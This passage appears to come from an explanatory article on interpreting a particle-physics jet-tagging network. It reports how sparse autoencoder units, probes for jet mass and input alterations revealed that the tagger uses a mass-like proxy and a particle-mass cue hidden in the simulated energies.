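Of 12,211 units in the last particle layer, 917 passed the removal test, and 259 of those also followed a known feature. Only 37 of the 259 reappeared after retraining, and 16 of the 37 came from autoencoders whose units reappeared more often than in the controls, which used an untrained network and shuffled activations. None remained significant after correcting for the number of units tested.

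The failure concerns individual units. As a group, 7.5% of the trained network's units passed the removal test, compared with less than 0.4% of the controls. When Neeraj and Sarkar removed all the units that followed jet mass, accuracy fell by between 0.039 and 0.091 in nine autoencoders, several times more than when they removed random groups of similar strength. The network therefore seems to use mass, or something close to it, but spreads the information over many directions that each autoencoder divides up differently.

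Between 9% and 63% of ordinary units passed an earlier version of the removal test, which had weaker controls. Using that version, Neeraj and Sarkar would have reported 58 successes.

### The network's version of jet mass

Even when a probe can read jet mass from the network, the network may be encoding something that only resembles it. Neeraj and Sarkar tested this by splitting the most energetic particle in each jet into two exactly parallel ones. This should not change jet mass, which is infrared and collinear (IRC) safe. In units of each quantity's normal spread across jets, the calculated mass changed by 0.00014, but the mass that a probe read from the network changed by 0.066. The true particle count changed by as much as the probe's reading, because the split adds one particle.

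The same happened with the energy flow polynomials and the N-subjettiness ratios, and in a second version of the tagger that also receives particle types. The probes were imperfect, so part of the shift may come from their errors. But the split also changed the original version's predicted class for 7.3% of jets, and that measurement does not depend on any probe.

Physicists add the true jet mass to an augmented network, but the low-level network appears to use a substitute that is partly mixed with particle counting. An explanation in terms of the true mass would therefore suggest that the network is less sensitive to poorly understood soft and collinear effects than it is.

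### Particle masses hidden in the input

Many of the autoencoder units followed whether a particle was a muon, although the tagger receives no particle types. Neeraj and Sarkar traced this to the energies. A particle's energy depends on its momentum p and its rest mass m:

$$E = \sqrt{p^2 + m^2}$$

The simulation calculates each particle's energy from its momentum and the mass for its particle type. For a momentum of 2 GeV, the energy is 2.0000 GeV for a photon, 2.0028 for a muon, 2.0049 for a pion, 2.0600 for a kaon and 2.2092 for a proton. A network given the exact energy and momentum can therefore work out the mass.

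To measure how much the tagger depends on this cue, Neeraj and Sarkar recalculated the energies with different masses and left the momenta unchanged.

| Change to the particle masses | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| All set to zero | 0.106 |
| Muons only set to zero | 0.016 |
| Kaons and protons given the pion mass | 0.022 |
| Masses shuffled among the particles in each jet | 0.115 |

The loss of 0.106 is for a network trained with these masses and then tested on jets without them. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input, and a network trained without the masses might do better, so the figure does not measure how much the masses contribute to the task. The version of the tagger that receives particle types directly lost only 0.018, which suggests that it relies less on the hidden cue.

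Detectors such as ATLAS and CMS can rarely tell an energetic kaon from a pion, so giving both the pion mass may be the most realistic of these changes. The network could still separate charged hadrons from photons, which have no mass.

A hidden cue like this can mislead any method that starts from a list of expert features. Suppose someone adds the number of charged hadrons to this tagger and its accuracy stays the same. The low-level network may already compute this number from the masses, because in this simulation charged hadrons have mass, while photons and neutral hadrons have almost none. But since the official inputs do not include charge, someone unaware of the cue would naturally conclude that the feature is useless for the task.

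If the list contains only features built from momenta and angles, it cannot describe the cue. An augmented network would still use the raw data and might give that data high relevance. High relevance would suggest the features had missed something, but not that the missing information came from how the simulation assigns masses. A search guided by the low-level network could also pick a feature that happens to correlate with the masses, and physicists might then mistake it for a discovery about jets.

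Neeraj and Sarkar found the cue because they compared the units with particle types, information the network was not supposed to have. It is therefore worth including such features in the list. It is also worth altering the raw inputs directly, because this can reveal a dependence that no listed feature describes.
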